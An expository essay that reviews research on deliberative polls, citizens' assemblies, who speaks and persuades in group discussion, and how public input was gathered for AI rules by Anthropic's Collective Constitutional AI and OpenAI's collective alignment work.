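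One difference remained, in how people planned to vote. In October 2020, 59.5% of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. The researchers suggest that the weekend caused a "civic awakening", after which people followed politics more closely and voted more in line with their policy views. But the participants had been better educated than the control group from the start, and about a third of a point more liberal on the policy score. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers attributed about 2 percentage points of Biden's support to the weekend's shift in policy views, far less than the 15-point difference between the groups.

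### What changed minds at Europolis

In May 2009, shortly before elections to the European Parliament, 348 people from across the European Union met near Brussels for a three-day deliberative poll called Europolis. They discussed immigration and climate change in 25 small groups, with interpreters so everyone could speak their own language. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) compares them with a control group of 729.

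The participants became somewhat more favorable to immigration and to action on climate change. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Sanders found that the event shifted immigration attitudes by 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The participants also became more positive about the European Union, which was not one of the two topics. This may have come from meeting friendly people from other member countries rather than from arguments about immigration or climate.

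Europolis surveyed its participants four times, so it gives some idea of when their opinions changed.

| Average on a scale from 0 to 10 | Recruitment | Arrival | End of event | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to immigration | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 |
| Importance of immigration | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 |
| Climate action over economic growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 |
| Importance of climate change | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 |

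On all four measures, more than half of the rise between recruitment and the end of the event happened before the participants arrived. By then they had received briefing materials and knew they would soon discuss the subject with strangers. The election campaign may also have contributed, and we can't rule this out because nobody surveyed the control group at those two points. Either way, the discussions probably don't account for the whole change.

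Sanders then considered five explanations for why people had changed their minds: they were unusually open to persuasion, they had learned more facts, their group's discussion had been better, they had conformed to their group, or they had found the experts, politicians, documents or informal conversations useful. None explained the changes. By his count, the models for the last four explanations contained 72 estimates, of which chance alone would make three or four statistically significant. Only four were, and one of those was in the opposite direction from what he expected.

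This counts against Fishkin's theory, which implies that the people who learn most should change their opinions most. But Sanders had only crude measures of the discussions. He judged the quality of each one by the average rating its members gave it, because the project could afford to code the transcripts of only seven groups. A group average can't show which arguments a particular person heard, or how unequally the members spoke.

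*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) used finer measurements and reached a different result. It recorded who said what to whom at a nationally representative event, and how well each speaker justified it. Well-justified arguments that one participant addressed directly to another consistently predicted changes of opinion. If this holds generally, a written reason sent only to a company's staff would have less effect than the same reason given in conversation. But the study did not randomly assign who received good arguments, so people who were already wavering may have attracted more of them.

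*Beyond Polarization* also reports that at another event, group members who never spoke on a topic moved toward the side with more support in their discussion, though slightly less than those who did speak. Hearing others may therefore be enough to shift someone's view. This is again a correlation, and the silent members may have responded to the balance of opinion in the room as much as to the arguments.

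### Rankings that fit together

Deliberation can also help a group reach a decision without bringing its members closer to agreement. Suppose three people rank three possible rules for an AI assistant: it never gives its political opinions, it gives them only when asked, or it gives them unprompted.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never | On request | Unprompted |
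| B | On request | Unprompted | Never |
| C | Unprompted | Never | On request |

A majority prefers "never" to "on request", "on request" to "unprompted", and "unprompted" to "never". Whichever rule the company chooses, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. Condorcet also discovered this problem, which political scientists call a majority cycle.

C causes the trouble by ranking the compromise last. If C comes to think that answering on request is at least better than silence, "on request" beats both alternatives by 2 to 1. The three people still disagree about which option is best, but their rankings are now "single-peaked", meaning that the options can be placed on a line, here from least to most outspoken, so that each person likes them less and less moving away from their favorite in either direction. With three options, rankings are single-peaked if there is an option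 that nobody ranks last.

In a 2013 paper, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether deliberation has this effect. They used several deliberative polls in which participants ranked options before and after deliberating. For each set of rankings, they found the largest share of participants whose preferences were single-peaked along the same line. That share tended to rise after deliberation, and it rose more on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Participants did not generally agree more about which option was best, so growing consensus can't explain the result.

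With three options and no ties, the measured share cannot fall below two-thirds, because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of people. It is also unclear whether the discussions caused the change, because a briefing that presents the three options in order from most cautious to boldest may itself lead readers to see them in that order. Separating the two effects would require a comparison group that reads the briefing and ranks the options without discussing them.

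### When everyone in the room agrees

In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They divided the participants into ten small groups, each drawn from a single city, to discuss a global warming treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private answers. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

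Sunstein offers two explanations for why like-minded groups move toward more extreme views. Members mostly hear arguments for their own side, and they adjust their views to keep up with the people around them. Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning predicts the same outcome. More reasons would make the first problem worse if they all supported the same side.

The Colorado groups differed from a deliberative poll in their membership, but they also had no balanced briefing or trained moderator, and they tried to agree on a verdict. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, the Finnish researchers who had studied the discussions on nuclear power, later tested whether like-minded groups would still become more extreme with those safeguards. In 2012, they invited about 200 people to discuss immigration, divided them into supporters and skeptics, and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups.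 Every group had a briefing, a moderator and rules for discussion. The skeptics became more favorable to immigration, even in groups of only skeptics.

This experiment isolates the effect of the group's membership, because everyone had the same briefing and moderation, but it can't show which safeguard prevented the groups from becoming more extreme. Kim Strandberg and colleagues came closer to showing that in another Finnish experiment, published in 2019, on the position of the Swedish language. Like-minded groups that talked freely became more extreme, and those with a moderator and rules did so less. Such rules usually include justifying one's opinions and listening respectfully, so this is some of the best evidence that a demand for reasons could help. But the moderator or the other rules could also have made the difference.

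In another experiment in June 2010, thousands of Americans discussed the federal budget at town halls in 19 cities, where organizers assigned them to tables at random. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, used the seating to estimate how people's views responded to those of their tablemates. They did not find the polarization that Sunstein's theory predicts. Because the seating was random, the results are good evidence that tablemates influenced one another, but they don't show whether this happened through argument or example.

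### Many deliberative polls together

In 2022, Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn published a study of small groups in 21 deliberative polls. They counted one group's ratings on one issue as a case, which gave them 2,601 cases. They looked for three distortions: members' views becoming more alike, a group moving toward the extreme it already leaned toward, and a group moving toward the initial views of its more advantaged members, such as men and educated people.

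None of the three was common or strong. Members became very slightly more alike, and groups moved slightly toward the middle and away from the views of advantaged members. This is reassuring about deliberative polls in general. However, some groups could become more extreme and others less so while the average stayed near zero, so a company that runs one event with thirty groups would want to check its own. The study also covers only events with random groups, moderators and balanced briefings, so it doesn't contradict the Colorado result.

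*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) pooled 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on average, about a third as much as it did on the most divided proposals in 2019. The standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13, but some of that decrease may come from asking the same questions twice, because ratings also converge in control groups that only fill in the surveys.

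Studies of all kinds of discussion have mixed results. In 2023, Didier Caluwaerts and colleagues reviewed eighty papers on deliberation and polarization. According to *Beyond Polarization*, about half reported an increase in polarization and about half a decrease. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones and combines different meanings of polarization. But it does show that the effect on disagreement varies with who takes part and how organizers run the discussion.

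*Beyond Polarization* also proposes measuring opinion change with Kendall's tau, a standard statistic that doesn't depend on the spread of opinions. It is calculated by comparing every pair of people to see whether the one who gave the higher rating before still gives the higher rating afterward. If 80% of pairs keep their order and 20% swap, tau is 0.6. In two large international deliberative polls that Meta sponsored, one of them on generative AI, participants changed order more than the control group did on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. So individuals were changing their minds even where the overall spread looked stable.

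The researchers see this reshuffling as a possible sign of real persuasion, since people who merely drift toward the same average keep their order. But conformity can also reshuffle people when their groups have different averages. If someone at 4 joins a group that averages 8, and someone at 5 joins a group that averages 2, they can swap places by drifting toward their own groups, even if neither hears a good argument.

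### Ireland's assemblies

Ireland has used citizens' assemblies on some of its most divisive questions. Its Constitutional Convention, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79% of the members who voted favored allowing same-sex marriage, and in a 2015 referendum 62% of voters approved it. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens and a chair then spent five weekends on abortion. In 2017, 64% voted to make it lawful without restriction as to reasons, and most of them favored a time limit. The next year, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

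These votes show that an assembly can reach a conclusion that the public later accepts. They don't show that discussion changed anyone's mind, because there is no comparison with similar people who did not attend. Polls had found majority support for same-sex marriage before the convention discussed it. But in 2024, voters rejected two amendments on family and care that followed from the work of an assembly on gender equality, though the government had altered the assembly's proposals.

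A smaller pilot event is more informative about the effect of talking. In 2011, a project called We the Citizens brought 100 people together for a weekend to discuss political reform and the economy. *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) compared them with two other groups on the economic questions. One group of 101 people had been interested in attending but couldn't, and received the same expert papers at home. The other was a control group that only answered the surveys.

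Opposition to a property tax fell from 58% to 40% among those who attended, and support for water charges rose from 62% to 85%. Neither view changed significantly among people who received only the papers. The researchers concluded that talking matters more than information. Fishkin and colleagues agree, and cite two earlier deliberative polls in which the views of people who received only information changed little.

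The Irish evidence is weaker than it looks from these percentages. O'Malley and colleagues also measured how far each person's opinion moved, in either direction. Attendees' opinions moved more than those of the comparison group on seven of eight questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, the sale of state assets and the return of university fees. On both, the two invited experts had agreed with each other. Attendees heard the experts speak and could question them, while the comparison group had only the mailed papers, which some may not have read. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of a weekend with experts and fellow citizens, beyond that of the papers, and doesn't isolate the effect of citizens talking to one another.

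Other studies have found more change before discussion begins. O'Malley and colleagues describe a Danish deliberative poll on the euro in which participants were interviewed at recruitment and again three weeks later, after they had received the briefing materials. Their opinions moved more between those two interviews than during the deliberation weekend. In a 12-person citizens' jury that Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied, the information phase also mattered most. Both studies lacked a control group, but the early shifts at Europolis fit the same pattern.

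These findings may differ because only some participants expected a discussion. The Danish and Europolis participants read their briefings knowing they would soon have to discuss them, while the Irish people who received papers at home knew they would not. Tetlock's experiments suggest that expecting to justify a view can change how people think about it. If that happened here, a company might get some of the benefit of a deliberative poll by telling people that a discussion is coming and surveying them just before it starts. Researchers could test this by sending everyone the same briefing and telling only half to expect a discussion.

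### People who stay at home

Everyone who attends one of these events has agreed to give up their time. In the Irish pilot, 45% of those surveyed said at first that they might be interested, but fewer than 30% were still interested when they heard the date. The people who came were more interested in politics than the control group. Of the 600 people invited to Europolis, 348 attended, and they were more educated and knowledgeable than the control group.

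Sanders gave extra weight to participants who resembled underrepresented people in education, gender and political interest, and found much the same effects. This weighting helps, but it can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a willingness to be persuaded. Suppose that 30% of a country would accept an invitation and shift by a full point, while the other 70% would not shift at all. If everyone attended, average national opinion would move by only 0.3 of a point. Organizers can get a fairer control group by recruiting willing people and then turning some away at random. That would reliably estimate the effect on willing people, but not show how everyone else would respond.

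A more basic gap is that none of these events included groups that met without exchanging reasons. A study could give some groups the same briefing and the same experts, but have them spend their small-group sessions looking at one another's anonymous ratings instead of discussing the issue. If their opinions changed as much as those of the groups that talked, the participants' own reasons would have added little. Researchers would probably have to do this online, because it would be hard to stop people staying at the same hotel from arguing about refugees over dinner.

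An event the size of America in One Room would be large enough to give a rough answer. With 40 groups of 13, half of the groups talking, and a tenth of the variation lying between groups, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. That is about one point on a scale from 0 to 10 if the standard deviation is 3. The whole Europolis event moved opinions on immigration less than half as much.

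## Whether asking for reasons favors articulate people

A deliberative poll counts everyone's final rating equally, but some participants may have more influence on those ratings than others. Suppose a warehouse worker and a lawyer are discussing whether an AI assistant should share its political views. The worker says, "My father asked one how to vote, and he believed every word." The lawyer says that a single company could sway millions of voters at once. They have much the same worry, but if the organizer has asked for reasons, the lawyer's remark is more likely to end up in the notes.

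### The objection and the replies

In *Against Deliberation*, Lynn Sanders (1997) argued that giving everyone the right to speak doesn't make a discussion equal, because some kinds of people routinely speak more and get a more respectful hearing. They are usually the people who were already better off. She proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people describe how things look from their own position without having to argue for a conclusion everyone could share.

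Iris Marion Young made a similar point about ways of speaking. Calm, general argument sounds reasonable to people who learned it at school or at work, while someone who makes the same point hesitantly or angrily may sound confused. Young wanted discussions to include rhetoric, storytelling and greeting, in which people acknowledge one another before they argue. Scudder (2015) reads both theorists as saying that allowing only rational argument favors people who already have power, including white men.

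The objection is partly about how well people argue and partly about how others receive what they say. If the worker has had less practice at arguing, a patient moderator could help by asking what the story about the father suggests for the rule. But if the others discount whatever a warehouse worker says, a better argument won't help much.

Deliberative democrats reply that much of the evidence for the objection comes from juries, which lack the safeguards of a well-run public consultation. In American jury studies, men and better-educated people speak more, and the foreperson is nearly always a man. In *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, Siu (2017) argues that deliberative polls can avoid this inequality, partly because participants receive briefings with arguments from both sides, which reach even those who rarely follow politics, and partly because moderators encourage everyone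 in a small group to speak.

Another reply is to accept more kinds of speech, such as stories, which many deliberative theorists now regard as a legitimate way to contribute. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) describes a European Union project that trains facilitators to value different ways of communicating and to notice who holds power in the room. The project finished its first pilot assembly in Colchester, England, in early 2026.

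Inequality can enter a consultation when people decide whether to take part, when they speak or write, and when others respond to them. An advantage at one stage may not carry over to the next. For example, a participant who talks for twenty minutes may have less influence than a respected one who says a single sentence.

### Scoring how well people justify their views

To compare speakers fairly, researchers need a measure of justification that doesn't depend on whether they agree with the speaker. Jürg Steiner and colleagues developed one, the Discourse Quality Index, for parliamentary debates. Coders score each speech's justification quality, meaning whether the speaker gives reasons and links them to a conclusion. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, used four levels, illustrated here with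 the political-opinions rule.

| Score | What the speech contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No justification | "Assistants shouldn't share political views." |
| 1 | A weak link between reason and conclusion, or only an illustration | "They shouldn't. My father asked one how to vote, and he believed every word." |
| 2 | A reason clearly linked to the conclusion | "They shouldn't, because one company could then sway millions of voters at once." |
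| 3 | Several well-developed reasons | The argument above, plus an explanation of why a warning wouldn't prevent this and why users lose little if the assistant sets out both sides |

The score depends on the structure of the argument, so a well-constructed case for a terrible rule can get a 3. The worker's story gets a 1 even if the others learn a lot from it, which is the kind of ranking Young objected to. Someone who gets a low score didn't argue in a particular way, but may still have said something useful.

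Gerber and colleagues addressed part of this problem by coding storytelling separately. They also coded whether speakers appealed to the common good, asked questions, and showed respect for migrants and for other people's arguments. People who gave sophisticated justifications also tended to tell stories, which counts against the idea that privileged people argue while everyone else tells stories. However, this doesn't show that listeners give arguments and stories the same weight.

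### Who takes part

Some groups are less likely to attend deliberative events. Europolis participants were better educated than the control group. In the American deliberative polls that Siu studied, 18% of participants were nonwhite, compared with 28% in a national election survey from the same period. However, people with high incomes were not overrepresented in those polls, making up 37% of participants and 40% of survey respondents.

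These figures don't measure how many people stayed away because they didn't want to defend their views. Others may have been busy that weekend or had no childcare. CORDIS reports that the European project recommends help with childcare, transport and digital skills, which would reduce practical barriers but not the fear of sounding foolish. To measure that fear, an organizer could randomly assign people to receive one of two invitations, only one of which says that participants will have to explain their views, and compare who accepts.

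Surveys provide more direct evidence, because researchers can see who reaches a text box and leaves it empty. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that, on average, about 18% of its American panel members skipped an open-ended question, compared with 1% or 2% for an ordinary question. People with less education skipped more often. The political scientist John Geer argued in 1988 that people who leave such questions blank mostly lack interest in the subject, not the ability to answer. If so, a compulsory box would mainly exclude people who don't care much about AI rules, though the rules may still affect them.

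Even if many people quit at the text box, the average rating may change little. Suppose 40 of every 100 people who start a survey are graduates, and 10% of the graduates and 25% of the others quit at the box. That leaves 36 graduates and 45 others, so the graduates' share rises from 40% to 44%. If graduates rate the rule one point higher on average, the overall average rises by 0.04 of a point. The company can correct for this by giving extra weight to the nongraduates who stayed, provided they hold roughly the same views as those who quit. It can also avoid most of the problem by accepting ratings from people who leave the box blank.

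Discussion can also lead some people to give an opinion when they otherwise wouldn't. *Beyond Polarization*, the January 2026 study of online deliberative polls, reports the share of "no opinion" answers before and after each event. In the poll that Meta sponsored in 2022, that share fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants, and from 9.4% to 7.6% in a control group that only answered the surveys. "No opinion" answers don't affect an average rating, so having fewer of them gives a few more people a say in the result.

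The objection is right that these events and written questions miss some groups more than others. There is much less evidence that requiring reasons keeps people away from discussions. The requirement clearly does cause people to drop out of surveys, but a company can do a lot to limit the damage.

### Who speaks and writes more

The strongest evidence of unequal speaking time comes from an American experiment on gender. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five. Each group had to choose the fairest way to share money its members would later earn by correcting spelling. The groups talked for about 25 minutes without a moderator, then voted by secret ballot. Some groups needed a majority and others had to be unanimous, and each group had between zero and five women.

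If everyone in a group of five talked equally, each person would use 20% of the talking time. The table shows the average share per woman and per man in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
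| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Men spoke significantly more in five of the eight kinds of mixed group. Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke for little more than half as long as each of the men, but the gap disappeared when there were four women. Under unanimity, women in a minority spoke nearly as much as the men, but a lone man among four women took up 29% of the speaking time.

Karpowitz and colleagues think this is because a group that must be unanimous can't ignore anyone, so the rule encourages whoever is outnumbered to speak. Outnumbered women then speak for roughly an equal share of the time, while outnumbered men, who already spoke their share, speak for more than theirs. Differences in people's views about redistribution did not explain the pattern. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, which analyzes a large experiment of the same kind, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant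 also found that women received more negative than positive interruptions while speaking when they were few and the group decided by majority rule.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the decision rule and the number of women affect who talks. But the study included only white, non-Hispanic people discussing one subject, and the researchers did not vary whether participants had to give reasons. The most useful lesson for a company may be that a small detail, such as how a panel votes, can matter as much as what the moderator asks people to say.

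Siu found a different pattern in deliberative polls, which have moderators and take no group votes. She studied five American polls held between 2002 and 2005, four of them online by voice, with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in speaking time, words or number of statements. In discussions of health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each and white participants for 13. People with higher incomes used more time and words but spoke less often.

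The speaking-time comparisons cover only two of the five polls, because the other transcripts did not identify speakers. Siu is also deputy director of the Stanford center that runs these polls. Still, her results are hard to reconcile with the claim that privileged people always dominate. Moderators may have kept them from doing so, especially online, where they could mute a speaker or reorder the queue. But the polls differed from the gender experiment in many other ways, and no one randomly assigned groups to have a moderator or not.

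An online format doesn't guarantee equal participation. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (Showers, Tindall and Davies, 2015) found that participation was about as equal across individuals in live online voice discussions as in person, but much less equal in a written forum. The forum seemed to help balance contributions by men and women, but online formats appeared to reduce participation by Black people and increase it among white people. All the participants spoke English and had internet access, so the study leaves out people whom an online format would exclude altogether.

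People who speak for longer do not necessarily argue better. Gerber and colleagues compared how well people argued at Europolis by coding 944 speeches on immigration from 13 of its 25 groups. They recorded whether each person had ever reached a high standard on each of six features, then combined the results as examiners combine answers to test questions of varying difficulty. In their model, the log odds that a person reaches a standard equal γ(β − α), where β is the person's ability, α is the difficulty of the standard and γ is how sharply the standard separates stronger speakers from weaker ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of reaching the standard.

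Good argument was far from universal but not confined to a tiny elite. An average participant had about a 70% chance of telling a relevant story, a 50% chance of explicitly respecting someone else's argument and a 37% chance of giving a sophisticated justification. Ten percent of participants met all six standards.

The largest inequality was by social class. People who described themselves as working class scored 0.39 points lower than others, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1. The whole gap came from southern, central and eastern Europe, with none among western Europeans. In central and eastern Europe, working-class participants scored about a point lower than others from the region, and none gave a sophisticated justification. Gerber and colleagues found no reliable difference between men and women, or between people with more and less schooling. But the survey recorded only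 the age at which people left education, which doesn't identify who had a degree.

The researchers scored each person on their best performance, which may explain part of the class gap, since someone who spoke ten times had more chances to do well than someone who spoke twice. Adjusting for translation did not change the results, though it could have affected scores because the coders worked from translations unless someone spoke English, French or German. Middle-class people from the same countries also needed translation. Weaker speakers were somewhat more likely to say they had kept thoughts to themselves for fear of how others would react, which suggests that some had more to say.

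Siu found almost the reverse when she counted the reasons people gave. Groups with more educated members gave fewer reasons, as did groups with more white members. She suggests that people who expect deference may feel less need to justify what they say. But she compared groups, not individuals. If less-educated people in a mostly educated group kept quiet or left out their reasons, the group's total would fall even if its educated members argued as fully as anyone. Her result casts doubt on the assumption that graduates always give more reasons, but it doesn't show that they give fewer.

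Writing is also harder for people using a second language, who have to find the words as well as the argument and may settle for a short answer that leaves out half their point. Letting people answer in their own language removes that obstacle, and translation software makes this inexpensive. However, everyone at Europolis spoke their own language, and the class gap remained.

Recording an answer by voice may help people who find writing hard. When Melanie Revilla, Mick Couper and colleagues tested voice answers in a Spanish smartphone survey, recorded answers were fuller than typed ones, but more of the people asked to record gave no answer. Some may have been on a bus or disliked the idea of a stranger hearing them. Offering both options seems better than requiring either, but it makes the answers harder to compare, since people who choose to speak may say more only because they are speaking.

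Differences in length can distort the results more than blank boxes do. Suppose that, of the people who completed the survey in the earlier example, the 36 graduates write 40 words each and the 45 others write 20. The graduates are 44% of the respondents but supply 62% of the words. An employee who reads everything and forms a general impression will spend most of the time on the graduates' views. The company could instead record which arguments each person made and report how many people made each one, so that someone who makes an argument at length is still counted once for it.

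The evidence on voice supports a limited version of the objection. Unequal speaking is common in groups without a moderator, and at Europolis a serious class gap in how participants justified their views persisted even with one. But these gaps vary too much between settings to be an inevitable result of asking people to discuss their reasons.

### Whose words move others

In the gender experiment, each group member privately named the person who had been most influential. People who talked more got more votes, and the researchers estimated that an extra ten percentage points of speaking time went with about 80% more votes. When women were outnumbered, a woman came first or tied for first in 2 of 16 groups under majority rule and 4 of 16 under unanimity. If gender had made no difference, a woman would have won in about 28% of these groups, or four to five of every 16. No woman who was the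 only one in her group won under majority rule.

These votes measure who seemed influential, which isn't the same as who changed anyone's mind. Group members may name whoever talked most because that person is easiest to remember. That reputation still matters because it affects who feels entitled to speak next time, but a company also needs to know whether the ratings changed.

Siu tested this by checking whether groups shifted toward the average opinion of their more privileged members. If privilege made no difference, about half of the shifts would go in that direction. Across the five polls, the figure was 52% for men, 54% for people with degrees, 53% for people with higher incomes and 48% for white people. The figure for degrees varied most across polls, from 45% to 71%. Siu counted only the direction of each shift, so a few large shifts toward graduates' views could go unnoticed among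 many small ones away from them. But the larger study of 21 deliberative polls measured the size of the shifts and also found no general movement toward the views of advantaged members.

In the two polls where she could identify the speakers, Siu also found no sign that people who talked more moved others toward their opinions. That result is much less certain because a test on so little data could easily miss a moderate effect.

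Even if groups do move toward educated members' views, the others might be right to listen, because the educated members might know something relevant, such as how easily users can change an assistant's default. Marina Lindell notes that people who know less about a subject tend to change their opinions more. Both learning and deference would produce that pattern. To tell them apart, researchers could give everyone the relevant facts before the discussion and see whether the less-educated members still changed their views more.

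Good justifications do seem to matter, though the evidence is not very strong. At Europolis, opinions on immigration changed more in groups whose speeches were better justified, although not in any particular direction. David Sanders had found no such link using participants' own ratings of their discussions. Gerber and colleagues' estimate was only just statistically significant, and it would not have been under a strict test that counted the 13 groups instead of their 174 members. People who argued well do not seem to have imposed their opinions in this case. The most skilled tenth of speakers changed their own opinions about as much as everyone else, and their initial views did not predict where others ended up.

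*Beyond Polarization* provides larger numbers from an American event in 2021. A language model scored each statement from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favor) for its support of a proposal, and from 1 to 5 for how well it was justified. The researchers then compared each group's average scores with the change in its members' ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows the estimated rise in those ratings when a group's average support score is one point higher.

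| Justification in the group | All members | Members who said nothing on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| One point below average | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| One point above average | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Justification mattered most for people who only listened, on average 28% of a group on any given topic. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people judge others' arguments more fairly than their own, because someone who hasn't spoken has less to defend. But the estimate for listeners is imprecise, and the link is only a correlation.

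The model behind this finding scored whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". The worker's story about the father would do well on that measure, although it scores only a 1 on the Discourse Quality Index. So the finding may show the power of the kind of speech that Young wanted to protect, rather than a disadvantage for inarticulate people. It can't show whether listeners give a worker's story as much weight as a lawyer's, because the researchers deliberately left out demographic information. The participants also came from colleges and similar institutions, so their education probably varied less than the public's.

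Studies of moderated discussions give little support to the fear that advantaged people pull everyone else toward their opinions. Unmoderated groups are more worrying, at least for women's perceived authority. None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring people to give reasons.

Respondents who give written reasons never see one another's answers, so an articulate answer might sway only the employees who draft the rule. A company could test for this by having an editor rewrite a few hundred answers in the same plain style without changing their content. Each employee would be randomly given either the originals or the edited versions and asked which concerns the rule should address. If employees who read the originals ranked graduates' concerns higher than those who read the edited versions, they would be responding to how people write as well as to what they want.

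## Public input on AI rules with and without reasons

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements and proposed their own, but nobody asked them to give reasons, so well-written justifications could not sway the people drafting the rules. Two years later, OpenAI asked people in 19 countries to explain every choice they made, and its staff had to work out what thousands of explanations implied for the Model Spec.

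### A constitution made from votes

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 process. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region, excluding people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on one another's statements. In pilots that began with an empty site, participants were often confused and made proposals outside the scope of the exercise, so the researchers started the main process with 21 example statements. They also required everyone to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced repetition and nonsense.

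Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical and offensive statements, along with proposals that a constitution can't implement, such as having the model report illegal activity. That left 275 statements.

To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups based on how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic was already using. This put the cutoff score at 0.723. The table shows how the scoring works for two imaginary statements if group A contains 80% of the voters.

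| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All voters agree | Score | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 99% | 70% | 93% | 0.69 | No |
| Second statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

The first statement is more popular overall but fails because the smaller group likes it less. This scoring stops a large group from outvoting a small one. But the votes don't show why 30% of group B didn't support the statement. They may have disliked a single word, and if they had given their reasons, the researchers could have reworded the statement and held another vote.

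The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and one using Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

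The public's model showed less social bias than the model with Anthropic's constitution on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including age, religion and disability. The two models did equally well at math and language, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to choosing it in about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

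The models also handled controversy differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the other refused to answer. But on political survey questions, the public's model seems to have declined more often to give an opinion. Huang and colleagues attribute both differences to the emphasis on objectivity.

It is hard to know whether the voters wanted this. One person who votes for an unbiased assistant may want it to keep its political views to itself, while another may want it to say what it thinks without favoring a party. Both click "agree", and training then determines which reading the model follows. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and that their method left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They suggest showing participants examples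 of a model's behavior, and say that letting participants deliberate might produce "a more reflective public voice".

The same ambiguity affects the study's finding of broad consensus. The researchers measured division over each statement as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. The median score was 0.25, which is what a statement with 85% for and 10% against would get. The agreement is real, but some of it was on statements with very little content. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing" among the statements that emerged from the process as shared values.

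### What OpenAI did with people's explanations

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people about particular responses rather than abstract principles. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write their explanations in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best response might depend on one's values. Every prompt came with four responses, one written by the model GPT-4o and three that OpenAI generated to represent different opinions about how to answer.

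Participants ranked the responses by their own preference and again by what they thought would be best for the world, and wrote a reason for each ranking. For the second ranking, they had to make something like the public-minded judgment that advocates of deliberative democracy want from voters, but no one was there to challenge it.

The participants never read the Model Spec, so to compare their rankings with it, OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model and had the model rank the same responses. Where people and the model disagreed most, OpenAI tried two ways of finding a change to the Spec that would bring their rankings closer.

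In the automated version, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher proposed changes after reading participants' answers, and a reasoning model then judged whether the written explanations supported each change, opposed it, or were irrelevant to it.

In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read everything if the number of participants grows much larger. Both methods also had to generalize from a comment about one conversation to a rule for all of them. Someone who writes "this answer is too preachy" about a question on eating beef may or may not want a less preachy assistant when the subject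 is drunk driving. OpenAI concedes that the only sure way to find out would be to ask people about the proposed rule, but it did not ask the participants about its final proposals.

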